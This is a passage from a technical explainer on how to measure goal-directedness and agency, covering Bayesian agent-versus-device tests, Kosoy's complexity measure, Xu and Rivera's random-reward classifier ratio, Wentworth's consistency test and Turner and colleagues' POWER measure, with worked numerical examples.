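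Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing all layers at once always did. So the information that determines the move is somewhere in the network, but they couldn't trace it to the places where the probes read it.

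### Optimal and random references

Comparing an agent with an optimal policy shows how far it falls short and which of its moves were mistakes, but not how many of its good moves chance would have produced. In a maze without loops, only one move from each cell leads closer to the goal, so an agent choosing at random among all four directions would be right 25% of the time. A random agent that never walked into walls would be right about half the time, because most cells have only two open directions. The model's 66.6% in these mazes is less impressive against a 50% baseline than against a 25% one.

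The choice of score also matters, because reaching a distant goal is much stronger evidence against chance than a high share of good moves. Half of the wanderer's moves would be right, but in a plain corridor 20 steps long, it would reach the far end within the 30 steps allowed less than once in a thousand runs.

Beating chance doesn't show that an agent is doing well. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a tougher baseline. Models ordered stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion and failing suppliers came and went. A model scores 0 if its costs match those of a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign, and 1 if they match the average costs of a reference policy that sees the same information as the model and calculates the probability of each problem. In one run, the rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932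 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude scored 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

In runs completed in July 2026, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. Orders could be anything up to 100 units a week, so an agent choosing at random would buy more than twice the normal demand of 20, and a negative score therefore doesn't mean worse than random. Scores above 1 occurred in 33 of 196 runs. They can occur even when the model's ability has been judged correctly, because the reference makes good decisions on average but a different decision can turn out better in a particular run.

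All four models detected 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, so the differences in cost came mostly from what they did next. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then fixed its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air deliveries and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way, and it scored −1.45. Unlike Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took single measurements, it did too much, which looks more like poor judgement than weak pursuit of the goal. Deb and Krishnan didn't adjust the score for this kind of ability. Their reference policy also uses the true probabilities of each problem, which the models had only in a rough description, so a low score could reflect a lack of information or ability.

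## Comparing a goal with a simple reactive rule

A machine that turns right whenever it meets a wall has no goal, but its behavior is easy to tell from a random walk. The tester therefore has to compare the proposed goal with simple rules as well as with chance.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* by giving the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and as an *agent* by giving a goal and assuming the system pursues it fairly well. The two descriptions are formal versions of Dennett's physical and intentional stances.

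The comparison is about which description works better, whatever is inside the system. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but its rule is an enormous list of numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter, so the goal is the better description. For a falling stone, the rule works better because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

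### How the test works

1. List the possible devices and give each a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Find the probability that each device would take the observed actions, and average these using the weights.
3. Do the same for a list of possible agents, each with a goal and a level of skill.
4. Start with equal odds for devices and agents, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

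Each description gets less weight as the list gets longer, so a list can't win the comparison just by being long enough to contain one that fits.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to the kind of cell in front (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and the last action. That makes 24 situations with four actions each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, or about 280 trillion. Devices can also act partly at random. If a device has been in a situation n times and took a given action k times, the predicted probability that it will take that action next time is (k + 1) / (n + 4). This starts at 1/4 and rises to 2/5, then 3/6, if the device keeps taking that action.

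The calculation considers only four agent goals, one for each balloon, and weights them equally. An agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. The calculation averages over ε from 0 to 1. For example, suppose only one action is best at each of ten steps. An agent with one particular goal gets all ten right with probability 1/11, and the goal's weight of 1/4 reduces this to 1/44. Random actions would all be right about once in a million attempts. One mistake among the ten lowers the 1/44 to 1/1,320, whether the mistake is serious or harmless. MEG, by contrast, gives serious mistakes a lower probability.

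### Results in the grid

The table shows the negative log-likelihood of each path, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the devices or agents gave it. Lower numbers mean better predictions. The last column converts the difference into odds.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
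| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

For the direct path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and exp(6.85) is about 940. With equal prior odds, the probability of an agent is therefore 940/941, or 99.9%. If a tester initially thought a device was a hundred times as likely as an agent, the final odds would be 9.4 to 1 in favor of an agent, a probability of about 90%.

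The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one because, despite its many mistakes, it is long and each step adds evidence.

For wall-following, the posterior that Orseau and colleagues report corresponds to a difference of 17.24, not 25.46, so one of their figures must be wrong. Either figure favours the device by at least 30 million to one. They note that an observer might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they didn't include that goal in the experiment. It would probably have predicted the triangle's path poorly, because many paths avoid walls and the goal doesn't favour any one of them.

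The four goals explain circling even less well. Guessing each of the 25 moves at random would score 25 × ln 4, or 34.7, which is better than the agents' 37.48.

### When neither explanation is good

On the random path, the test gives a 92% probability of a device. But a uniform policy, which gives each of the four actions a probability of 1/4, fits the path better than either the devices or the agents. Its negative log-likelihood is 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, compared with 141.64 for the devices and 144.11 for the agents. The test has no third option, so the 92% means only that the devices fit the path better than the agents did.

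The list of devices includes one that acts at random in every situation, but most of the weight is on other devices. The predictions improve only as evidence builds up separately in each situation, whereas the uniform policy requires no learning.

Adding random actions as a third explanation fixes this. If all three explanations start with equal odds, the random path has about a 95% probability of coming from random actions, 5% from a device, and 0.4% from an agent.

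### An agent that changes its mind

In another experiment, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. An agent with a single goal would have had to make many mistakes to take this path, so the negative log-likelihood was 92.14 under the agent hypothesis, against 64.49 under the device hypothesis. The path was therefore about a trillion times more likely under the device hypothesis.

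Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agents' figure fell to 30.30, and they were now favored by about 700 trillion to one.

A model in which the agent changes goals at every step could fit almost any path, but each change lowers the model's log-likelihood. At step 30 the reduction is about ln 31 + ln 4, or 4.8 nats, compared with only 1.4 nats for guessing one move at random. A change of goal therefore improves the fit only if the new goal predicts several moves.

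The second result is better because it is reasonable to let people change their minds. But the conclusion reversed even though the triangle's behaviour stayed the same. Odds as high as a trillion to one mean only that one list of explanations fits far better than the other, and the right explanation may be missing from both.

### Telling a habit from a goal

The same method applies to the agent that goes right in ten separate four-ending environments. Random actions are an unlikely explanation, but the agent may have a habit of going right, or it may have a favourite ending in each environment.

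Suppose the tester doesn't know in advance which way the habit goes or how strong it is, and so treats every probability of going right as equally likely. The chance of ten right turns is then 1/11, or 9.1%. With random favourites, the chance is 5.6%, as before. The odds favour a habit by only 1.6 to 1.

The tester can learn more by moving the three endings to the left. After ten right turns, a left turn has a probability of 1/12 under the habit and 3/4 under random favourites. If the agent goes left, the odds in favour of goals rise ninefold to 5.6 to 1. This one environment, where the explanations disagree, provides more evidence than the ten in which they agreed.

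### Including every possible device

The grid results depend on which devices and goals are on the lists. If the devices could also sense the direction of the magenta balloon, the rule "step towards the balloon" might predict the direct path as well as the goal does. The triangle would then be a borderline case like the thermostat.

Orseau and colleagues describe a version that includes every device a computer could simulate, which avoids having to choose a list. Each device gets a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits in its program, and goals get weights the same way. The negative log-likelihood of this mixture exceeds that of the best device by at most that device's length × ln 2. For a device with a 100-bit program, the limit is 69 nats however long the path, so the prior matters less as observations accumulate.

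Xu and Rivera treat UPS as a rough approximation to the mixture of devices, but the approximation is poor for simple habits. In an environment with ten states and four actions, UPS gives "always go left" a probability of about one in a million, the same as every other policy, whereas a prior based on length makes it one of the most likely policies.

No program can calculate this version exactly. It also limits how much evidence a tester can gather that something is an agent rather than a device. One of the programs it considers is a general planner, which works out the best actions for any goal, so every agent can also be described as a device that combines the planner with a goal. That description is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed that fixed amount, however long the tester watches.

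The planner is a problem because program length ignores running time. The *speed prior*, which is computable, also penalises programs that take a long time to run. It therefore penalises a device for the time it spends planning, but not an agent, because the definition of an agent already assumes that it finds good actions. As a result, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, for example 2^(−2 × length).

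They give no reason for doubling the penalty rather than, say, tripling it, and the choice can determine the result. If a goal takes 50 bits to describe, doubling adds another 35 nats to the agent's penalty, which is more than any difference between a device and a winning agent in the grid.

### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a score instead of a probability. It compares the complexity of a policy with the complexity of the goal that the policy serves. As Xu and Rivera write it, the score of a policy π is

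g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

- U is a utility function, and M is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). M determines the agent's prior beliefs about its environment.
- K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something.
- The minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π, given U and those beliefs.

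If the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent takes 1,000 bits, and the goal and beliefs take 200 bits to describe, the agent scores at least 800. A high score means that the goal is easy to state but hard to achieve as well as the agent does. The score uses the shortest such program rather than the agent's own, so an agent can't raise its score by being needlessly complicated.

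A toy that always turns left scores close to zero because its whole policy fits in a very short program. Inventing a goal to fit a complicated policy doesn't raise the policy's score, since describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy. Random policies also need long descriptions, but Kosoy conjectures that almost all of them score low because no short goal explains what they do. If this is true, the measure distinguishes goal-directed policies from both simple habits and random behavior, without having to classify a random walker as a device.

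*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* similarly defines an agent's *telos* as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to it. People might score low on this measure. Some utility function can always describe human choices, but it may be hardly simpler than a list of the habits and instincts behind them.

Kosoy notes that changing the machine used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant. That constant matters little for very complex agents, but it can matter a lot in small tests. The four-ending example has only six deterministic policies, so specifying one takes fewer than three bits, and the constant could easily be larger than that.

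The measure also ignores running time. A fairly short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible game to the end, although no real computer could finish the search. Winning at chess therefore scores low on the measure, however hard it is in practice. Kosoy plans to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that takes computing resources into account.

No general method can find the shortest program for a policy. Compressing a description gives an upper limit on its complexity, but Kosoy's score is a difference between two complexities, so if the tester overestimates both, the score could be too high or too low.

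Finding the goal is a further problem. The natural candidates are the utility functions with the highest or near-highest scores. Kosoy conjectured that for an ideal agent with known beliefs, these would all be essentially the same. This was false, though a modified version might be true.

### Can behaviour separate agents from devices?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether anyone can distinguish a goal from a simple reactive rule, even in principle. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some goal in some environment.

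The proof uses an environment in which the agent has a 3/4 chance of success at every step, as long as it has always followed the policy. Once it deviates, it can never succeed again. The goal is to succeed at least once. An agent that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, but any other agent has some chance of failing because it might deviate before its first success.

This resembles the reward function that rewards exactly what the agent does, except that here the agent's beliefs are chosen to fit its behavior. Requiring a sensible goal is therefore not enough to rule it out. For example, a mouse that runs in circles is acting optimally if it wants cheese and believes that cheese may appear at any moment as long as it stays in the circle.

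The result complicates the agent-or-device test, which uses Bayes' rule to compare agents and devices as rival hypotheses. *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a less technical companion paper, describes them as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. If the circling mouse is both a device and an optimal agent, it is unclear what "the probability that it is an agent" means.

The theorem shows only that some goal and set of beliefs will fit the behaviour, not that they are useful for prediction. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining behaviour by beliefs like the circling mouse's would often be fruitful, and they acknowledge that they can't yet use their framework to tell which explanations are better. The agent-or-device test can compare explanations because it gives contrived ones little weight, but the result depends on the weights, which the tester chooses.

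Orseau and colleagues can accept this, because they present their probability as subjective, dependent on the observer's prior knowledge and computing power. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that any judgement about agency depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary and on what the observer counts as the source of its actions, as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and as adapting. In the grid experiments, for example, the experimenter could dictate the triangle's moves. If the system includes the experimenter, even the circling had a purpose, to show what a device looks like.

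Abel and colleagues suggest choosing between such frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, but they don't work out how. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They would instead look inside the system, where they argue that an agent's own activity must change how it processes information, although this alone doesn't make something an agent.

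The two approaches disagree about AlphaGo's policy network. After training, the network turns positions into moves in a fixed way, so it fails Kagan and colleagues' condition. Yet the goal of winning describes the network far more simply than its weights do. The condition may matter for deciding whether a system is responsible for what it does, which is one of Kagan and colleagues' concerns. The goal helps predict the network's next move whether or not the network meets that condition.

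## Comparing policies for random rewards with policies drawn at random

The agent-or-device test needs a list of goals and a weight for every device. Dylan Xu developed a measure that replaces both with random sampling, at first with mentoring from the AI researcher Richard Ngo and later with Juan-Pablo Rivera. It divides the probability of drawing the agent's policy under URS by the probability of drawing it under UPS:

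G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

The first version, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024), calls this ratio coherence. Xu and Rivera's version, presented at a NeurIPS workshop, calls it goal-directedness. If G is 1, the policy is equally likely under both procedures. Because UPS gives every policy the same probability, the average of G over all policies is always 1, so if some policies score above 1, others must score below it.

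### Exact scores for six policies

In the four-ending example, the ratio is easy to calculate for all six deterministic policies. These figures put the random rewards on the endings:

| Policy | UPS | URS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then R1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Right, then R2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Right, then R3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Left, but would take R1 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0.5 |
| Left, but would take R2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0.5 |
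| Left, but would take R3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0.5 |

Each ending has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward. If R2 has the highest reward, only "right, then R2" is optimal. If L does, the agent goes left, but an optimal policy must still include the best exit at the second choice. The three exits are equally likely to be the best, so each of the three policies that go left is optimal with probability 1/12.

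Each of the six policies is optimal for some reward function, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that the agent has no goal. An agent built to reach L that never fails scores 0.5. The ratio is only evidence about how the policy arose. A tester who starts with even odds between URS and UPS should move to 1.5 to 1 in favour of URS after seeing the agent go right, and to 2 to 1 against URS after seeing it go left.

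This evidence builds up slowly. Ratios from separate environments multiply, so ten right turns in ten environments give odds of about 58 to 1. But an agent with random favourite endings turns left a quarter of the time, and every left turn halves the odds, so it would typically take about 23 environments to reach 20 to 1.

### Pacing between two rooms

Now suppose an agent can stay in room A or room B, or walk from one to the other. Each of the four transitions gets an independent random reward, and γ is so close to 1 that only the long-run average reward matters.

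| Policy | UPS | URS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 1/4 | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Settle in B | 1/4 | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Walk back and forth forever | 1/4 | 7/24 | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 1/4 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Always staying in the current room is optimal only if the two rewards for staying are almost equal. Otherwise an agent in the worse room should move to the better one. Walking back and forth is optimal if the average of its two rewards exceeds both rewards for staying. If all four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an average of m exceeds both with probability m². The mean of m² is 7/24, so walking back and forth is optimal with probability 7/24.

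A toy that paces between the rooms out of habit therefore scores above 1. If the rewards depend on the rooms instead of the transitions, pacing is never better than staying in the room with the higher reward, and the four ratios become 2, 2, 0 and 0.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

In larger environments, drawing random reward functions and counting how often they produce the agent's policy takes too long. With ten states and four actions there are about a million policies, so a policy with a ratio of 1 turns up about once in a million draws. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier:

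1. Toss a fair coin. Draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails.
2. Repeat this many times, recording which procedure produced each policy.
3. Train a classifier to estimate p, the probability that a given policy came from URS.
4. Calculate G = p / (1 − p).

The last step follows from Bayes' rule. Since the coin is fair,

p = ½ P(π | URS) / [½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS)]

The halves cancel. The probability of UPS, 1 − p, has the same denominator as p but P(π | UPS) as its numerator. Dividing p by 1 − p therefore gives P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS), which is G. In the four-ending example, a perfect classifier would give p = 0.6 for "right, then R2", so G = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a policy that goes left, it would give p = 1/3, so G = (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5.

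The formula requires accurate probabilities, not just correct labels. It gives the ratio for the classifier's input, which may be only part of the policy. In the four-ending example, a classifier given only the first move can still produce the right ratio, because the ratio depends only on that move. A classifier given only the exit the agent would take at the second choice gives p = 0.5 for every policy, since all three exits are equally common under both procedures.

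### Ten thousand small environments

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with ten states, four actions and a γ of 0.9. All transitions were certain, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was, known as a self-loop. In half of the environments they drew random rewards and found an optimal policy. In the other half they drew a policy by UPS. The classifiers, which never saw the rewards, had to tell the two kinds of policy apart using one or more of these sets of features:

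- the policy itself, with a full description of the environment;
- how many steps the agent takes from each starting state before it begins repeating itself, and the length of the loop it ends up in;
- whether the policy takes a self-loop in each state, and how many outgoing arrows it meets, meaning states that the agent could reach directly from those it visits.

Self-loops were the most useful feature, followed by outgoing arrows and then the distance to a loop. Combining features improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. Policies with fewer self-loops and more outgoing arrows were more likely to come from random rewards. Results were similar whether the rewards came from URS or USS.

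The role of self-loops makes sense, because a policy drawn by UPS takes a self-loop in at least a quarter of the states on average, or 2.5 out of ten, while an optimal agent stays put only if it can't do better elsewhere. Staying for a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Leaving for a self-loop two steps away that gives a reward of 0.9 per step is worth 0.81 × 9, or about 7.3, if the agent gets no reward on the way.

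Xu and Rivera link both features to power-seeking because they are related to POWER, a measure of how much an agent can achieve from a state. Optimal policies in these environments seem to keep more options open. But a program that chose at random among the actions that lead to a different state would never take a self-loop either. A classifier that relies on self-loops would give this program a high score, even though it has no goal.

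### Environments where the ratio is uninformative

The ratio is close to 1 for nearly every policy in environments with random transition probabilities, where optimal policies are spread about as evenly as those drawn by UPS. Xu and Rivera found that making the rewards sparser didn't help distinguish the two sets of policies. Random environments with deterministic transitions gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

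The ratio is also not very informative about very short-sighted agents. When γ is 0, URS with rewards on actions is the same as UPS, so these agents would score 1 on average, like policies drawn at random. Xu and Rivera, however, argue loosely that such agents should score low.

Another version of the measure divides the probability under USS by the probability under URS, to show whether a policy suits sparse rewards in particular. In the small environments, the classifiers couldn't tell USS policies from URS policies. Xu, Ngo and Soto found this a little surprising, because the same classifiers could tell USS and URS policies from UPS policies. But this result is expected if USS and URS produce nearly the same policies. About half the transitions carried a reward under USS, so the rewards weren't very sparse.

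In the four-ending example, with rewards on the endings and ties broken at random, the two distributions are identical. The USS-to-URS ratio is therefore 1 for all six policies, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

### Wentworth's consistency test

When rewards can come at every step, every policy is optimal for some reward function. John Wentworth raised this in the discussion of Xu, Ngo and Soto's post and proposed a stricter test for long-term goals. A policy passes if it could be optimal for some reward function that depends only on the final outcome. His *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) explains the idea in full.

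If only the final outcome matters, a state is worth as much as the best state the agent can move to next:

V(state, t) = max V(next state, t + 1)

This is a special case of the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The equation is the same for every final goal, so the tester doesn't need to know what the agent wants. The tester only looks for values that satisfy the equation and make the agent's choices the best available. No such values exist for an agent that would swap a carrot for a pizza, a pizza for a cookie, and a cookie for a carrot, because the cookie would have to be worth more than the pizza, the pizza more than the carrot, and the carrot more than the cookie.

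A reward function that gives everything the same value would fit any policy, so the tester has to exclude it. One way is to require an indifferent agent to choose at random, so that a consistent choice counts as a strict preference.

With rewards at every step, the test would rule nothing out, because the tester could pick any values and make them correct by setting each reward to the value of the agent's present state minus that of the next. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also stresses that the result depends on setting the earlier rewards to zero, and adds that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

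Settling in A and settling in B both pass this test. Pacing fails because the agent prefers B when it is in A and A when it is in B. Staying in the starting room also fails. With rewards on transitions, the URS-to-UPS ratio for pacing was 1.17, so the two methods disagree about pacing. With rewards on the rooms, they agree on all four policies. Part of Wentworth's objection is therefore about whether the random rewards are assigned to transitions or to rooms.

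As with GARP, passing means little until the tester knows how often a random policy would pass. In the two rooms, a random policy passes half the time. If an agent can keep any of three snacks or swap it for either of the others, only 3 of the 27 policies pass, the ones that always choose the same snack. With ten states that are all one step apart, only 10 of the 10 billion policies pass.

In the four-ending example, all six policies pass because the choices branch and never meet again, so no choice can contradict another. To find values that fit a policy, the tester can start each ending at zero and subtract a point for every departure from the policy needed to reach it. If the agent goes left but would take R2 at the second choice, L gets 0, R2 gets −1, and R1 and R3 get −2. The same is true of a language model writing text if each state is the text so far, because every new word makes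 the text longer. Any deterministic rule for choosing the next word would pass, even if it produced aimless text.

The same discussion also suggests checking whether the agent always takes the shortest path to its chosen ending, and whether its choices between nearer and farther endings imply a single ranking. A policy that contradicts itself only occasionally could then get partial credit.

The other suggestion uses the policy's *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities of moving between states. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it is low if the agent quickly settles in one place. It is 1 if the agent always settles in the same room, and 2 if it paces between the rooms or stays where it starts. The commenter who proposed it notes that distance to a loop can be misleading, because an agent that does nothing is in a loop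 immediately.

### The taxi game

Xu and Rivera also tried their measure on Taxi, a game in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive them to the right place. The game has 500 states and six actions, so there are about 10³⁸⁹ deterministic policies. They used Q-learning to train 50 policies on URS rewards and 50 on USS rewards, for 10,000 episodes each. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error.

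The classifiers were neural networks that take into account how the states are connected. Their only input was the policies, because the value estimates tended to be smaller under USS and would have revealed the label. With enough training, a classifier could separate USS from URS with a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that gave each label a probability of 0.5.

The success is plausible, since rewards under USS were much sparser than in the small environments, with only 1% of states carrying one. But the classifiers used afterwards were chosen for having a test loss below 0.6, and each test set had only about 20 policies, so some classifiers could have passed by luck.

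They then ran the classifiers on policies made in other ways:

| Policies | What Xu and Rivera expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game's own rewards | High ratings | Far more like URS than UPS, but also more like URS than USS |
| The same, improved by searching ahead | Higher ratings | About the same, with less confidence |
| About half the choices to stay put changed to moves | Lower ratings | Even more like URS |
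| 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi gets stuck in loops | Lower ratings | About the same |

Taxis trained for only ten episodes already got high ratings in the URS-versus-UPS test. Ten episodes is far too few to learn the game, so the classifiers weren't responding to skill.

Xu and Rivera suggest a reason the taxis didn't look like USS policies. The game's large reward, 20 points for a delivery, can be earned only once, whereas an agent with random rewards can collect the same rewards repeatedly. The rating also depended on what counts as sparse. When 10% of the states carried a reward under USS, all the policies looked much more like USS policies.

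The added loops were meant to make the policies fail Wentworth's test, but they didn't change the classifiers' ratings. Xu and Rivera then swapped every action in these policies with its neighbour on the list of actions. In Taxi, this makes the car drive north instead of south and west instead of east, and drop passengers off where it would have picked them up. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably detecting how often a policy stays put, which the swap preserves.

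They also consider whether Wentworth's definition is at fault. They measured how far the value estimates of a policy trained on the game's own rewards were from satisfying his version of the Bellman equation, and found that the gap grew during training. This is not evidence against the definition. In Taxi, the agent loses one point for an ordinary step and ten for an illegal pickup or drop-off. Correct estimates must therefore miss Wentworth's equation by 1 or 10 for those actions, while an untrained table of zeros satisfies it exactly.

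### Sparse training of a language model

In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera looked for the same distinction in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained some copies with a *dense loss*, which measures how well the model predicts every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and others with a *sparse loss*, which uses only one or ten tokens. A classifier then learned to tell the two kinds of copy apart by their internal activations.

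To see whether this would carry over, they tested the classifier on copies fine-tuned on Orca-Math, another set of maths problems. A classifier trained on one-token and dense models correctly placed the ten-token models between the two. A classifier trained on ten-token and dense models rated one-token models as sparser than ten-token models, although it had not been trained on any one-token models. Accuracy for the dense loss was above 70%.

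So the classifier detected a real difference in training, but it is doubtful that this difference has anything to do with goals. An agent with sparse rewards may have to plan many steps ahead to reach one, whereas a model with a sparse loss only predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote. Its predictions don't affect what comes next, so planning would help it no more than it would help a model with a dense loss.

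If the tokens are chosen at random, the two losses are even the same on average. The loss on one random token is a noisy estimate of the average loss over the whole text. Both models are therefore learning the same task, but one gets much less information from each text. The classifier may simply be detecting how much a model has learned, or how noisy its training was. (Xu and Rivera describe the tokens as random in most places but as the last ones in others. If they were the last ones, the sparse models would have learned mainly to finish answers, which is another difference unrelated to planning.)

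To test this explanation, one could fine-tune a baseline model with the dense loss on far fewer texts, matching the sparse model's total number of training tokens. If the classifier also labeled this model sparse, it would be detecting the amount of training.

Xu and Rivera also report that a classifier identified a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) as sparse with about 66% accuracy. DPO trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. They count DPO as sparse because it updates the model only once per text. But each update depends on the probability of every token in both answers, so DPO isn't much like a loss on a single token.

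Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a model, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal states. A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether classifiers could identify a network's task from its weights. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance.

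That result is a useful warning, but it doesn't contradict the Llama experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard used raw weights, and networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. The copies of Llama all began with the same weights, which makes their activations easier to compare. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind. Xu and Rivera didn't test whether a classifier trained on the Llama copies would still work on a different model.

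### Ground truth and intermediate baselines

Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they cannot check a measure of goal-directedness the way one can check a thermometer in ice water, because nobody can say with confidence how goal-directed a given policy is outside toy examples. Using a policy's performance as the reference would assume that training for reward produces goals, which is what they wanted to find out.

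A tester can still check whether a classifier estimates the ratio correctly. In the four-ending example the correct answers are 1.5 and 0.5, and a similar check is possible in any small environment. Even Taxi is small enough that a tester can calculate an optimal policy exactly for each random reward function. Training the classifiers on these policies would prevent them from picking up side effects of Q-learning.

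Checking whether the ratio itself captures goal-directedness is harder. The tester could include policies that should clearly score low, such as a program that never stays put but otherwise moves at random. In Taxi, the policies with swapped actions served this purpose and exposed the problem.

If a policy is very easy to tell from UPS, the classifier's p is close to 1, where small errors matter a lot. With p = 0.9999 the ratio is 9,999, but with p = 0.999 it is only 999. Xu and Rivera would use their intermediate baselines to split the comparison into steps:

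P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

Two ratios of about 100 multiply to about 10,000, and each requires a p of only about 0.99. Uniform value sampling could provide a further step. So could *uniform trajectory sampling*, in which the tester draws a path at random, then a reward function that makes the path optimal, then an optimal policy for that reward function.

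The steps help only if classifiers can estimate each ratio, and errors in the estimates multiply. In the ten-state environments, the classifiers had already failed to tell USS from URS. If the two really are almost the same there, their ratio is close to 1 and the extra step doesn't help.

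## Measuring how much power a state gives

Xu and Rivera's ratio scores a policy, whereas Turner and colleagues score each state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, on average, if its reward function were drawn at random. They call this quantity POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It depends only on the environment, the discount rate and the distribution of reward functions, so a tester can calculate it before the agent acts.

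### The formula

For a state s and a discount rate γ,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- R is a reward function drawn at random, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in s.
- V*(s) is the discounted total that an agent collects if it starts in s and follows a policy that is optimal for R.
- E is the average over many draws of R.

The agent gets R(s) whatever it does next, so this reward doesn't reflect its control over the future. If the distribution always gave a high reward to an entrance hall, the hall would seem to give a lot of power even if its only door led to a cell. Subtracting R(s) leaves the rewards from the next step onwards.

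Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ puts POWER on the same scale as the rewards. An agent that receives r at every step collects r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without the first r, the total is γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the agent's future rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

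To apply this to the four-ending example, we must let the agent stay at its ending forever and collect the reward there at every step. Suppose every state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent at L has no choices left, so its POWER is the average of a single reward, 1/2. An agent at the second choice can take the best of three endings, and the highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so its POWER is 3/4.

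Those two values are the same at every discount rate. The POWER of the start varies with the discount rate, because an agent heading for an ending on the right first spends a step at the second choice and collects the reward there. It is 0.71 when γ is 0.5, 0.78 when γ is 0.9, and approaches 4/5 (the best of four) as γ approaches 1. If γ is below about 0.75, the start has less POWER than the second choice, although it can reach one more ending.

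A patient agent at the start loses POWER whichever way it goes, from 4/5 to either 3/4 or 1/2. Going right still counts as seeking POWER, because Turner and colleagues compare the available actions with each other. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average.

### Calculating POWER in larger environments

For small deterministic environments, Turner and colleagues provide a program that calculates POWER exactly. In larger ones, the tester can estimate it:

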